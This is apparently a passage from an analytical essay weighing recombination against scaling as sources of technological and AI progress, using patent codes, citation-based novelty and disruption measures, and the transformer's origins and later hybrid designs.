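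This casts doubt on the slowdown that Youn and colleagues found after 1870, but does not refute it, because Lafond and Kim counted a few hundred main classes rather than 161,000 detailed codes. The bias probably makes new technologies look rarer in recent decades than they were, since examiners may not yet have given the latest ones their own codes. *Identifying the sources of technological novelty in the process of invention* (Strumsky and Lobo, 2015) also used the current codes, so the same doubt applies to its estimates of how rarely new technologies appear. *Sources of inventive novelty* (Strumsky and Lobo, 2019) reports the "same story" from two classification schemes. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on the choice of scheme, but backdating could still bias both if examiners revise them in the same way.

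Another difficulty is that examiners assign codes only for what is novel in a patent. The Wright brothers' "flying machine" patent of 1906 covers a method of controlling a flying device, so an engine would not appear among its codes, even though it was necessary for flight. A patent with a single code may describe a machine with hundreds of old parts. The fall in single-code patents could therefore mean that inventors combine more technologies, or that examiners describe the novelty in finer detail. Longer lists of codes also make exact repeats less likely, because a patent with ten familiar codes and one trivial addition counts as a new combination.

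### Why a high share of combinations proves little

Even with perfect patent codes, it would be hard to find an invention that couldn't be described as a combination. Simonton (2021), in *Scientific Creativity*, cites an analysis of 100 breakthrough discoveries and 100 historic inventions in which every one broke down into a combination of earlier elements. This is weak evidence that recombination causes breakthroughs, because the analysis covered only successes, and 200 forgotten inventions might well have given the same result.

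The key measure is how much more common new combinations are among breakthroughs than among ordinary inventions. In an example with invented numbers, 100 of 10,000 patents are breakthroughs, and new combinations make up 70 percent of the breakthroughs and 60 percent of the ordinary patents. The 60 percent is close to the real share for patents as a whole.

| | Breakthroughs | Ordinary patents | Chance of a breakthrough |
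|---|---|---|---|
| New combination | 70 | 5,940 | 1.16% |
| Reused combination | 30 | 3,960 | 0.75% |
| All patents | 100 | 9,900 | 1.00% |

If 70 percent of breakthrough patents and 60 percent of other patents are new combinations, then learning that a patent is a new combination should raise its estimated chance of being a breakthrough only from 1 percent to 1.16 percent. The odds rise by a factor of 0.70 ÷ 0.60, or about 1.17. The 70 percent figure alone is therefore nearly useless for predicting which patents will be breakthroughs.

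The result hardly improves if every breakthrough is a new combination. There would then be 100 breakthroughs among 6,040 new combinations, a chance of 1.66 percent. Being a new combination cannot single out breakthroughs, because most ordinary patents are new combinations too. A rarer trait could predict breakthroughs much better. If 10 percent of breakthroughs and only 2 percent of ordinary patents had it, a patent with the trait would have a 4.8 percent chance of being a breakthrough, although 90 percent of breakthroughs would lack it.

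In AI, too, the fact that a celebrated model combined existing methods is weak evidence that recombination leads to capability, unless we also know how many forgotten models combined existing methods.

### What patents leave out

Patents are a poor record of scaling. An invention must be novel and non-obvious to be patented, so a company that builds the same machine ten times larger will often have nothing to patent. The high share of combinations among patents is therefore not evidence that recombination improved technology more than scaling did.

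Patent records also omit most failures. An inventor who tries 500 combinations and patents one leaves a single record. Fleming's average for previously untried combinations covers only those that someone thought worth patenting and an examiner accepted, so the average over everything inventors tried is probably lower. Without the number of attempts behind each success, we also can't tell whether testing capacity was holding inventors back.

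Patents also do not record how much money, labour or compute went into an invention. Two laboratories could patent similar training methods under the same codes, one after spending $1 million on experiments and the other after spending $1 billion. Hartog, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues (2024), in *Inventing modern invention*, had to combine records of 1.6 million patents with census data and information on corporate research to study how the United States became a leader in technology. Without such additional data, the steady 60 percent fits either view. Inventors may have kept finding new combinations at little extra cost, or they may have needed ever larger budgets.

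## What citation measures of novelty show

A scientific paper's reference list gives a rough picture of the earlier work it combined, and later citations of the paper show what other researchers did with it. AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, so their papers should be a better record of new methods than patents.

### Unusual pairs of journals

Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, treated the journals in a reference list as the components of a paper. They list every pair of journals that a paper cites and count how often each pair occurs across all reference lists. They then shuffle the references among papers at random, many times, and count again. The shuffled counts show how often the pair would occur by chance, and the comparison gives each pair a z-score:

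z = (observed count − average shuffled count) ÷ standard deviation of the shuffled counts

If a sociology journal and a physics journal occur together in 50 reference lists, against an average of 80 after shuffling, with a standard deviation of 10, their z-score is −3. The pair is therefore an atypical combination, one rarer than chance would predict. Two sociology journals that occur together 900 times, against an average of 200 with the same standard deviation, have a z-score of 70.

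A paper that cites seven journals once each has 21 journal pairs. The median of their z-scores shows how conventional the paper's sources are as a whole. The 10th percentile, here the third-lowest score, shows whether the paper also has some unusual pairs. A single reference to a distant journal can be enough to lower the 10th percentile, because that journal is in six of the 21 pairs.

Uzzi and colleagues applied this to 17.9 million papers from all fields and found that most science is very conventional. A later book chapter, *How Atypical Combinations of Scientific Ideas Are Related to Impact*, gives their figures for the 1980s and 1990s. Fewer than 4 percent of papers had a median score below 0, and more than half had one above 64. Only 41 percent had a 10th-percentile score below 0.

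Uzzi and colleagues found that the papers with the highest impact were mostly conventional but had a few unusual pairs. Papers of this type were twice as likely as others to be highly cited. Teams were 37.7 percent more likely than solo authors to add unusual pairs to a familiar base. Bardhi and Callander reported a similar pattern for patents, where the best searches join a familiar idea to a novel one.

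If "highly cited" means the top 5 percent, doubling the chance means that about 10 percent of these papers would qualify, and most still would not. Citations also show that other authors found a paper useful to mention, but a new training method could attract many of them without making any system much more capable.

### Pairs that nobody had cited before

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) used a stricter test. They looked for pairs of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and sorted papers into non-novel, moderately novel and highly novel. *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) reports that citation counts varied more among the novel papers. Fleming found a similar spread among patents with untried combinations.

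Li and colleagues are not convinced that the wider spread means much. In many natural and social systems, groups with a higher average also vary more. If broad combinations attract more citations on average, their citation counts would vary more even if breadth carried no special risk.

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan also found that novel papers tend to receive recognition late. *A Review on the Novelty Measurements of Academic Papers* (Zhao and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of Gregor Mendel's work on heredity, which other scientists took up only after 34 years. Such delays make it harder to use citations to judge recent AI research, because a method may be obsolete before its paper has had time to collect them.

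Neither first-time combinations nor atypical journal pairs reliably indicate a breakthrough. Li and colleagues cite a study by Fontana and others that tested both measures on 230,000 physics papers from 1985 to 2005. Both were strongly associated with interdisciplinary work but only weakly with recognised breakthroughs such as Nobel Prize-winning papers.

### The disruption index

Measures of unusual pairs look only at what went into a paper. The disruption index, also called the CD index, measures whether later authors still cite the paper's own sources. Funk and Owen-Smith introduced it for patents in 2017, and other researchers adapted it to papers. The formula is:

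disruption = (F − B) ÷ (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references. B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references. R is the number that cite at least one of the references but not the paper. The index runs from −1 to 1. Analysts usually count citations from the first five years after publication.

If F is 100, B is 40 and R is 60, the score is (100 − 40) ÷ 200 = 0.3. A positive score means that most papers that cite the paper don't also cite its sources, perhaps because it has replaced them. A negative score means that most do, so it seems to have extended them.

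The score also depends heavily on how often a paper's sources are cited. If the same paper had cited one very popular article, R might be 1,860 instead of 60, and the score would fall to 60 ÷ 2,000 = 0.03, even though the paper's content and the citations it received would be the same.

Missing data have the opposite effect. Suppose a database loses the paper's reference list. The 40 papers that cited both the paper and its sources now seem to cite only the paper, so F rises to 140. B and R fall to zero, and the score becomes 140 ÷ 140 = 1, the highest possible. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* that any paper with no recorded references scores exactly 1 if at least one later paper cites it, and has no score otherwise.

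### Unusual sources and disruption

Li and colleagues studied about 41 million journal articles from 1965 to 2020 and found that papers with more atypical sources had lower disruption scores in every broad field, period and team size they examined. Their second paper, *Innovation by Displacement* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025), reports the same result. Both findings are the opposite of what we would expect if joining distant ideas produced breakthroughs.

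The association could arise because some scientists cite widely and others challenge established work. To rule this out, Li and colleagues compared two versions of the same work, such as a preprint and the journal article that followed. The first paper used 3,382 such pairs and the second 2,461, with an average gap of 2.5 years. When the later version had more atypical references, it tended to be less disruptive. Each extra point of atypicality was associated with a 0.0009 fall in the disruption score.

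That is a small effect in absolute terms, but most disruption scores are close to zero. On the scale Li and colleagues use, the most atypical 5 percent of papers score above 23.4, while the most disruptive 5 percent score above only 0.02. A ten-point rise in atypicality would lower disruption by 0.009, nearly half of that 0.02 threshold.

Their explanation is that ideas can be substitutes as well as complements. To replace an established idea, a new one must do the same job better, and a combination of distant ideas usually does a different job. For example, a "microwave TV" would be novel but would replace neither microwaves nor televisions. In support, Li and colleagues found that 52 percent of highly disruptive, highly cited papers shared a field label with their most-cited reference, compared with the 1.4 percent they estimated for chance.

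One weakness of comparing versions is that revised papers usually have longer reference lists. One example grew from 11 references to 47. Later authors then have more chances to cite one of those references, which automatically lowers the score. In the earlier example, suppose the revised paper adds a reference that is also cited by 20 of the 100 papers in F, and by 200 papers that cite neither the revised paper nor its other references. F falls to 80, B rises to 60 and R rises to 260, so the score drops from 0.3 to 0.05.

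Li and colleagues got the same result when they repeated the analysis with a measure based on the subjects of the references instead of their journals. But this measure is the greatest distance between any two subjects in the reference list, so it also tends to rise as the list gets longer.

Other evidence suggests the opposite. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (Fang and Evans, 2025) sorts citations by what else the citing paper cites. A citation is foundational if the citing paper also cites many papers that build on the cited work, extensional if it cites more of that work's own sources, and generalising if it cites neither. In the generalising case, the researchers probably used the cited work as a self-contained tool.

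Papers with mostly extensional citations tend to have low disruption scores, and Fang and Evans found that these papers' references were 0.35 standard deviations closer together in subject than average. Papers with mostly generalising citations tend to have high disruption scores, and their references were slightly further apart than average, by 0.05 standard deviations. The pattern remains when Fang and Evans control for the number of references. This comparison is indirect, but it makes a general trade-off between distant sources and disruption hard to accept.

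### Scores of famous breakthroughs

Li and colleagues also looked at papers that scientists regard as breakthroughs, using a survey in which 20 researchers nominated 190 papers as either disruptive or developmental. The disruptive nominations had an average score of 0.21, and the developmental ones −0.011. The table gives scores for six of the ten papers most often nominated as disruptive. Li and colleagues reverse the sign of the 10th-percentile z-score, so a positive atypicality means unusual sources.

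| Paper | Disruption | Atypicality |
|---|---|---|
| Watson and Crick on the structure of DNA (1953) | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Turing on computable numbers (1936) | 0.71 | −13.75 |
| Watts and Strogatz on small-world networks (1998) | 0.53 | 46.09 |
| The transformer (2017) | 0.46 | not calculated |
| Latent Dirichlet allocation, a model of topics in text (2003) | 0.42 | −24.37 |
| Simulated annealing, an optimisation method (1983) | 0.29 | 17.36 |

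Li and colleagues conclude that disruption identifies breakthroughs better than novelty does. But their test favours disruption, because they had asked the researchers for disruptive papers. It also does not show that breakthroughs have unusually conventional sources. Five of the nine top-ten papers with an atypicality score are above zero, as are four of nine landmark papers that *Nature*'s editors chose for the journal's 150th anniversary. Among all papers, the share above zero rose from nearly 20 percent in 1965 to over 50 percent in 2020, so the breakthroughs look fairly ordinary in this respect.

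Turing's paper is the best example for their view. All seven of its references were to mainstream mathematics and logic, yet it laid the foundation of computer science. But conventional references do not rule out recombination, here or in Kaplan and Vakili's nanotechnology patents, because an author can combine ideas from one field in a new way.

### The dispute over declining disruption

In 2023, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that science and technology had become much less disruptive since the mid-twentieth century. They based this on scores for 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. If they were right, researchers have been producing a growing number of combinations that replace less of the earlier work. On 12 August 2026, *Nature* published a critique by Holst and colleagues with a reply from Park, Leahey and Funk.

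The critique concerns records with missing references. Holst and colleagues found 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents in the original data with a score of exactly 1. A fault in the plotting software left these records out of the charts of the score distribution, but they were still in the main analysis. Holst and colleagues checked 100 papers and 100 patents that had a score of 1 and no recorded references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did list references. Such errors are more common in older records, which makes early science look more disruptive than it was.

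In the 2024 preprint, removing every record with a score of 1 almost eliminated the decline for papers and substantially reduced it for patents. Vincent Ginis, who led the research, said in a Vrije Universiteit Brussel statement that "almost the entire decline" disappears after correction. The *Nature* critique has a more cautious title, *Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption*. Ginis also said the result does not show science becoming more groundbreaking.

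Park, Leahey and Funk replied that the decline remains even with their critics' own corrections. In an earlier version of the reply, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), they used the critics' statistical model, which adjusts for papers without references, and found that the predicted score for papers fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010. That is close to the difference between the scores of an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel-winning one (0.131). For patents, the predicted score fell by 0.155 between 1980 and 2010.

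Much of the disagreement is about data. The original study of papers used Web of Science, a commercial database, while the critics relied partly on SciSciNet, a free one. Park and colleagues report that 23.1 percent of works in SciSciNet score exactly 1, compared with 4.3 percent in Web of Science. They found 48 of the critics' 100 sampled papers in both databases, and Web of Science had correct references for 45 of them. INSEAD adds that one in five works in the critics' sample is an editorial, obituary, book review or similar item rather than research.

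These faults are serious, but they don't refute the critique, because Holst and colleagues also found that the decline almost vanished in Web of Science. However, they could not identify the Web of Science papers without references, so they removed every paper with a score of 1, including any whose score was correct. According to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*, the critics say they have since reconstructed how the original study used Web of Science and that their conclusion holds. Funk says they did the reconstruction improperly.

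Both sides also compared the real citations with randomly rearranged ones. Holst and colleagues found that disruption declined almost identically in the random version, which suggests that the structure of the data produces the trend. Park and colleagues answered that the rearrangement leaves R nearly unchanged, so the two trends were bound to look alike. Without R in the formula, disruption still fell in the real data but stayed flat in the random data. This is weaker support than it seems, because the average random score was then about 1, the top of the scale, which left little room for a trend to show.

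A separate objection is that average scores should fall as science grows. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, argue that there is now far more work to cite. Longer reference lists make a later paper more likely to cite one of the earlier paper's sources, which lowers the earlier paper's score, as in the example of the revised paper. The Economist reports that, in their reanalysis of the data, disruptiveness may even have increased between 2005 and 2015.

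*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which Park, Leahey and Funk wrote with two colleagues, is an inventory of 105 studies, most of which report a decline. Some of the studies compare the text of patents, the features of mobile phones or images of Japanese woodblock prints instead of using citations. But many of the rest draw on the same few databases, so the 105 studies are not all independent tests. The inventory also presents the work of Holst and colleagues and of Fang and Evans as evidence of decline, although both groups dispute that reading.

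The average score probably did fall, but by much less than the original study implied. For AI, the average may not be the right measure, because, as with patents, a field that keeps only its best results loses little when the number of unremarkable ones grows. Li and colleagues found that the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same from 1965 to 2020, while the total number of papers grew enormously.

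### Citation scores of AI papers

The transformer paper, *Attention Is All You Need*, has a disruption score of 0.46, well within the top 1 percent of papers. Its most-cited reference is the 1997 paper on the LSTM, the design that the transformer largely replaced. Li and colleagues give citation counts of about 56,000 and 81,000 for the two papers, but they assign the counts one way in their text and the other way in their table. They give no score for atypicality, the standard measure of unusual combinations, because their version uses pairs of journals and the transformer paper mostly cites conference papers.

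Fang and Evans examined the transformer paper's reference list. Their method classifies both the LSTM paper and the 2014 translation paper that introduced attention as foundations, although the transformer kept attention and dropped the LSTM. Layer normalisation, which keeps a network's internal values in a stable range, counts as a generalising reference because the transformer uses it as a ready-made part. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, counts as one only under a slightly looser definition.

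Their results also change what a high disruption score means. About 74 percent of the citations that count as disruptive were generalising ones. A paper can therefore score well because many fields use it as a tool, even if it replaces nothing in them. The attention mechanism, for example, has spread from language to computer vision and biology. A high score for an AI method may partly show that it has become a popular component, which is evidence that later authors are recombining it.

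For AI research as a whole, the scores do not agree:

- Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, studied conference papers from 1995 to 2020. Disruption rose sharply after 2010.
- The inventory by Wu and colleagues lists a study of 646,100 AI papers by Tang and others, in which disruption fell from 1950 to 2014 and then began to rise.
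- It also lists a study of AI patents by Cao and Cai, who found a noticeable decline over the past two decades in nearly all branches of AI.

The rise among papers fits the arrival of deep learning, which made many older methods obsolete. It would also fit growing use of AI tools in other fields, where researchers have no reason to cite the tools' predecessors. The difference between papers and patents may simply reflect who files patents and how applicants and examiners choose what to cite.

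Liang and colleagues also compared universities with companies. In 2020 the median atypicality of papers from purely academic teams was 2.8 times that of papers from purely industrial ones. But industry papers were 42 percent more disruptive on average, and in 2022 industry teams produced 25 leading models in their data, against 2 from universities. Industry teams built most of the leading models despite using less unusual sources, which is some evidence for scaling, since companies have far more compute. Liang and colleagues controlled for subfield, team size, seniority and prestige when they compared papers, but those controls do not separate the effect of compute from that of ideas.

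Industry's advantage is also less clear when individual researchers are tracked over time. Wu and colleagues cite a study of 143,000 AI researchers by Jurowetzki and others, which found that researchers' work became less disruptive and less novel after they moved from universities to companies. Companies may hire people who have already done their most original work, or give them work that is harder to publish.

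### What reference lists leave out

All these measures assume that a reference indicates something about how a paper was made, but authors cite work for many other reasons, such as introducing a topic, comparing results or satisfying a reviewer. Fang and Evans checked where citations appear in the full text of about 3.2 million papers. Generalising citations are the type most likely to indicate that the authors used the cited work, but only 12 percent of them appear in methods sections, while 32 percent appear in discussion sections.

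Some components never appear in a paper's reference list. The sociologist Robert Merton observed that the most successful ideas become common knowledge, and authors stop citing them. An AI paper may rely on a standard optimisation procedure, a programming library and a widely used dataset without citing the original source of any of them.

Journals and conferences are also poor proxies for components. A researcher could be the first to combine three methods from the same conference, and the paper would still look conventional. Another could cite a neuroscience journal in a remark about the brain in the introduction, which would add an unusual pair of journals without changing the model.

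Word-based measures reflect a paper's methods more directly than citation measures do. Zhao and Zhang describe one for computer science that pairs the terms for a paper's research question with those for its method. They conclude that no automatic measure is generally accepted across fields. The task is hard for people too, as agreement among the CHIMERA annotators was modest even with the abstracts in front of them.

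Better citation measures would still miss the contribution of scale. A team that trains an existing design with ten times the compute can cite almost the same references as the original paper. Citations also don't show how much a component mattered. The transformer paper would cite layer normalisation in the same way whether the model failed without it or worked nearly as well, so finding out which is true requires an ablation.

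## The transformer as an assembly of earlier parts

Most of the transformer's parts had already worked in other systems when Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the design in *Attention Is All You Need*. They built it for machine translation, where the best systems were recurrent networks such as the LSTM. A recurrent network reads a sentence one token at a time and keeps a running summary, the hidden state. It computes each new state from the latest token and the previous state. Translation systems usually had two of these networks, an encoder that read the source sentence and a decoder that wrote the translation.

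### Where the parts came from

Early encoder-decoder translation models gave the decoder a single summary of the source sentence, the same size for five words as for fifty. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this fixed size was why the models translated long sentences badly. They kept the encoder's states for every word and added attention, which let the decoder draw on all of them. Before writing each word, the decoder scores every source word for relevance, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the states.

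Among models trained on sentences of up to 50 words, the one with attention scored 26.75 BLEU on English–French translation, compared with 17.82 for the one without. BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. Both models had the same training data, but the one with attention also had a second encoder network that read the sentence backwards, so attention may not explain the whole difference.

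The transformer's residual connections came from image recognition. They add a layer's input to its output, so the layer only has to learn a correction. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) used them to train networks of up to 152 layers. The transformer also uses the method from *Layer Normalization* (Ba, Kiros and Hinton, 2016), which adapted batch normalisation to suit recurrent networks, the kind the transformer was designed to replace. It was trained with the optimiser from *Adam* (Kingma and Ba, 2014), which sets the size of each parameter's update from that parameter's past gradients.

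The transformer's method of splitting text into tokens came from data compression. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) adapts a 1994 algorithm that repeatedly replaces the most frequent pair of symbols with a new symbol. Starting from single characters, the algorithm builds up common word fragments and whole words.

Even leaving out recurrence had precedents. *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* (Parikh, Täckström and colleagues, 2016) used attention without recurrence to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Its model matched the accuracy of the best LSTM-based one (86.3 percent) with about a ninth of the parameters. Jakob Uszkoreit, a co-author, later proposed replacing recurrence with attention in the project that produced the transformer. *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning* (Gehring, Auli and colleagues at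 Facebook, May 2017) appeared a month before the transformer paper. Its translation model used convolutions, which combine each word with its near neighbours, together with residual connections, position encodings and attention.

When the transformer was published, attention was less than three years old and layer normalisation less than one. Two teams reached similar designs within weeks of each other, which suggests that researchers find a good combination quickly once its parts are available. This fits Epoch AI's suspicion that large gains from existing parts are hard to find. However, this is only one case, and there is no record of the combinations that everyone has missed.

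### How attention works

For each token, the transformer computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. Comparing one token's query with another token's key gives a score for how relevant the second token is to the first. The value is the information the second token contributes if the score is high. The full formula is:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values, with one row per token, and d is the length of each query and key. QKᵀ scores every query against every key by taking their dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives positive weights that add up to 1.

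Take the sentence "the cat sleeps", with invented numbers and d = 4. The query for "sleeps" is (1, 1, 1, 1).

| Token | Key | Dot product | Divided by √4 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (10, 0) |
| cat | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (0, 10) |
| sleeps | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (10, 10) |

The output for "sleeps" is the weighted sum of the values, (3.3, 9.1). Two-thirds of the weight is on "cat", so the model's representation of the verb now includes information about its subject.

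Without the division by √4, "cat" would get a weight of 0.87. The effect is stronger with longer lists. If the entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product of two lists of length d has a standard deviation of √d, which is 8 for the transformer's 64-entry keys. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such large scores would make softmax almost insensitive to small changes, so the gradients used in training would be very small.

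The base transformer runs eight of these calculations, called heads, in parallel in each attention layer. Each head has its own queries, keys and values. A small network then processes each position separately.

### What removing recurrence changed

A recurrent network needs 1,000 sequential steps to read 1,000 tokens, because each state depends on the one before. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that the same dependence slows down the backward pass, in which the optimiser calculates how to correct the parameters. An attention layer avoids this dependence by comparing all the tokens in one matrix multiplication, and since the whole text is known during training, the model can be trained to predict every token at once. A mask sets the weights on later tokens to zero, so each prediction uses only the tokens before it. The trained model still has to generate new text one token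 at a time.

This suited graphics processors, which have thousands of arithmetic units that work in parallel. They multiply large matrices quickly, but many of the units sit idle when each small step has to wait for the previous one.

Attention requires a lot of computation for long texts. For n tokens represented by lists of d numbers, an attention layer needs roughly n² × d operations and a recurrent layer n × d². With d = 512, attention needs about a tenth as many operations as recurrence for a 50-token sentence and about ten times as many for a 5,000-token document. Still, the transformer let developers use far more hardware on a single text, and in this respect recombination made scaling easier.

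### Scores, costs and ablations

The table gives results for single systems, with training compute in FLOP. Expert layers contain many small networks, and each token uses only a few of them.

| System | English–German BLEU | Compute | English–French BLEU | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's recurrent system | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 39.9 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| Convolutional system | 25.2 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 40.5 | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
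| Recurrent system with expert layers | 26.0 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 40.6 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Base transformer | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Big transformer | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The paper's text gives 41.0 for the last French score, but its abstract and results table give 41.8. The big transformer trained for three and a half days on eight graphics processors.

For English–German, the big transformer scored 3.8 points more than Google's recurrent system with the same estimated compute. That is good evidence that recombination helps when compute is held fixed. But Vaswani and colleagues estimated compute by multiplying training time by the number of processors and their typical speed, so time when a processor was partly idle may count as compute. Some of the gain may therefore come from keeping the processors busier rather than from the model learning more from each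 calculation.

Scale also mattered. The base transformer scored below all three older systems on English–French, but it used only about a fortieth of their compute. The big version used seven times as much compute as the base and scored 1.1 points higher on English–German and 3.7 points higher on English–French, which had eight times as many training sentences.

Vaswani and colleagues also ran ablations on a separate set of English–German sentences, where the base model scored 25.8. The score fell to 24.9 with one attention head instead of eight, to 23.7 with two layers instead of six, and to 24.6 without dropout. Replacing the fixed position encodings with learned ones made almost no difference (25.7). They did not test the model without layer normalisation or residual connections, or with recurrence put back, so we can't tell from these experiments how much most of the inherited parts contributed.

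In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tested a transformer that replaced layer normalisation with a special scheme for setting its initial weights. It scored 61.7 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. Adding layer normalisation back raised the score to 70.4, so layer normalisation improved performance, at least in that setup.

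### What was new, and whether removal counts

Noam Shazeer proposed the division by √d, the multiple heads and the fixed position encodings. Under a narrow definition of recombination, the gains from these don't count as gains from recombination, but they look fairly small. Using one head lowered the score by 0.9 points, and learned position encodings, which Gehring and colleagues had already used, worked just as well as fixed ones. The base transformer beat the best earlier single system by 1.3 points on the German test, so even a one-head version might have been slightly ahead. Nobody can be sure of this, because the two comparisons used different sentences and the paper didn't test the model without the division by √d.

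The largest change was the removal of recurrence. This counts as recombination under the definition used here, although some would call it simplification. A better reason to count it is that removing recurrence required giving existing parts new roles. Recurrence had carried information between words and kept track of their order. Attention had to take over the first job and position encodings the second. Without position encodings, the encoder could not distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog".

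The transformer gives weaker support to the idea that breakthroughs come from combining distant fields. Apart from the compression algorithm, its main parts all came from neural network research, several of them from work on translation. The transformer better fits Kaplan and Vakili's finding about narrow search in nanotechnology.

AlexNet, the image-recognition network that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built in 2012, is a similar case. Convolutional networks dated from the 1980s, graphics processors were consumer products for video games, and ImageNet already had 1.2 million labelled training images in 1,000 categories. The three researchers combined these and cut the error rate in the main ImageNet contest to about 15 percent, against 26 percent for the runner-up. Recombination and scaling can be hard to separate as explanations, however, because the researchers used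 the graphics processors and the large dataset to scale up an old design.

### Changes that did not carry over

A test of recombination would be fairer if it included the combinations that failed, not just one success. Narang and colleagues came close to running such a test. They rebuilt more than 40 proposed changes to the transformer in the same code, with a baseline of 223 million parameters. They kept the training settings fixed and tried to match either the parameter count or the number of operations.

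Most of the changes to the transformer did not help. The exceptions were mainly small adjustments (such as a different activation function or a simpler form of normalisation), changes that made the model larger or slower, and methods that researchers had developed in the same codebase. The version with the lowest loss used expert layers and had five times as many parameters as the standard transformer, but it used about the same number of operations.

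Poor tuning could be another explanation, so Narang and colleagues tried 25 configurations of one disappointing design, the Universal Transformer. Only two improved on its first result, and neither matched the ordinary transformer. They also asked the inventors of 12 methods to check the new code. Six replied, and all confirmed that it was correct. As with patents, the success rate among everything researchers tried was probably even lower.

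Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with newer ideas in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*. They compared 19 changes with a 1.2-billion-parameter baseline on 12 benchmarks. Running 19 tests at the usual 5 percent threshold gives about a 62 percent chance of at least one false success, so they used a stricter threshold. Only two changes passed, and one of them failed to train in all three attempts at 3 billion parameters.

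The results at 3 billion parameters support recombination a little more. All seven promising changes that finished training still beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 percentage points. But they ranked differently than in the smaller model, where the gain from the best of them had been indistinguishable from noise. Most of these figures come from single runs, so the ranking is uncertain.

Attention Residuals, which let each layer draw selectively on earlier layers, were one of the failures, lowering the average score by about 6 points at both sizes. Yet Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) presents them as one of two main design changes in a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Zhao and colleagues tested one variant with settings they had not tuned for it, and they acknowledge that some failures might become useful at larger scales. If Attention Residuals are such a case, a laboratory that tested ideas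 only on small models would have rejected a useful one.

### Recurrence returns

In 2025 and 2026, several developers brought back recurrence in a modern form. The new recurrent layers keep a fixed-size memory, while attention stores a key and a value for every earlier token. A Kimi Delta Attention layer retrieves the value stored in its memory under the new token's key, compares it with the new value and writes the difference to memory. Older information gradually fades. Unlike an LSTM, such layers can process many tokens in parallel during training, because their updates are linear. They are worse than attention at exact recall, so developers combine the two. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) finds that the most common ratio in 2026 is about one full-attention layer in four. In Kimi K3, 24 of the 93 layers use full attention.

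The best-controlled evidence comes from *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI, 2026), which compares a 7-billion-parameter transformer, Olmo 3, with a version in which recurrent layers replace three-quarters of the attention layers. The hybrid reached the same loss with 35 percent fewer training tokens and the same MMLU score with 49 percent fewer. The transformer therefore needed about 1.5 times the compute to match the hybrid's loss and twice the compute to match its MMLU score. The comparison is imperfect because the hybrid had slightly more parameters and a few different settings.

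Merrill and colleagues also trained smaller models of both kinds and fitted the usual formula for loss:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N and D are parameters and training tokens, as before, and E is the loss that remains however large both become. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, B was 94.9 for the transformer and 83.7 for the hybrid. If the other terms are equal, the transformer needs (94.9 ÷ 83.7)^(1/0.22), or about 1.8 times, as much data to reach the same loss. When they let the exponents vary, they found no reliable difference between the two designs. The hybrid's advantage therefore looks like a constant factor, and both designs still need much more data for each further improvement. Their projection for larger training runs is less certain, and at 10²² FLOP the 95 percent interval for the difference in loss includes zero.

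Hybrids of linear and full-attention layers can provably represent some problems related to running code that neither kind of layer can represent alone. But the hybrid model compared with Olmo 3 scored lower on code after pretraining (17.1 against 19.6) and moved slightly ahead only after further training on selected data. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) concludes that adding even exponentially more linear layers to the full-attention ones brings only a marginal theoretical gain. Both theoretical results may hold, since each depends on its own assumptions about tasks and layers.

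*Kimi Linear* (Yu Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also reported gains from a hybrid, which beat full attention in matched tests on short texts, long texts and reinforcement learning. Replacing a part with a better one can also help, even when the arrangement stays the same. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reported that in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters, replacing an older recurrent layer with Kimi Delta Attention lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised scores on a harder version of MMLU by 5 points.

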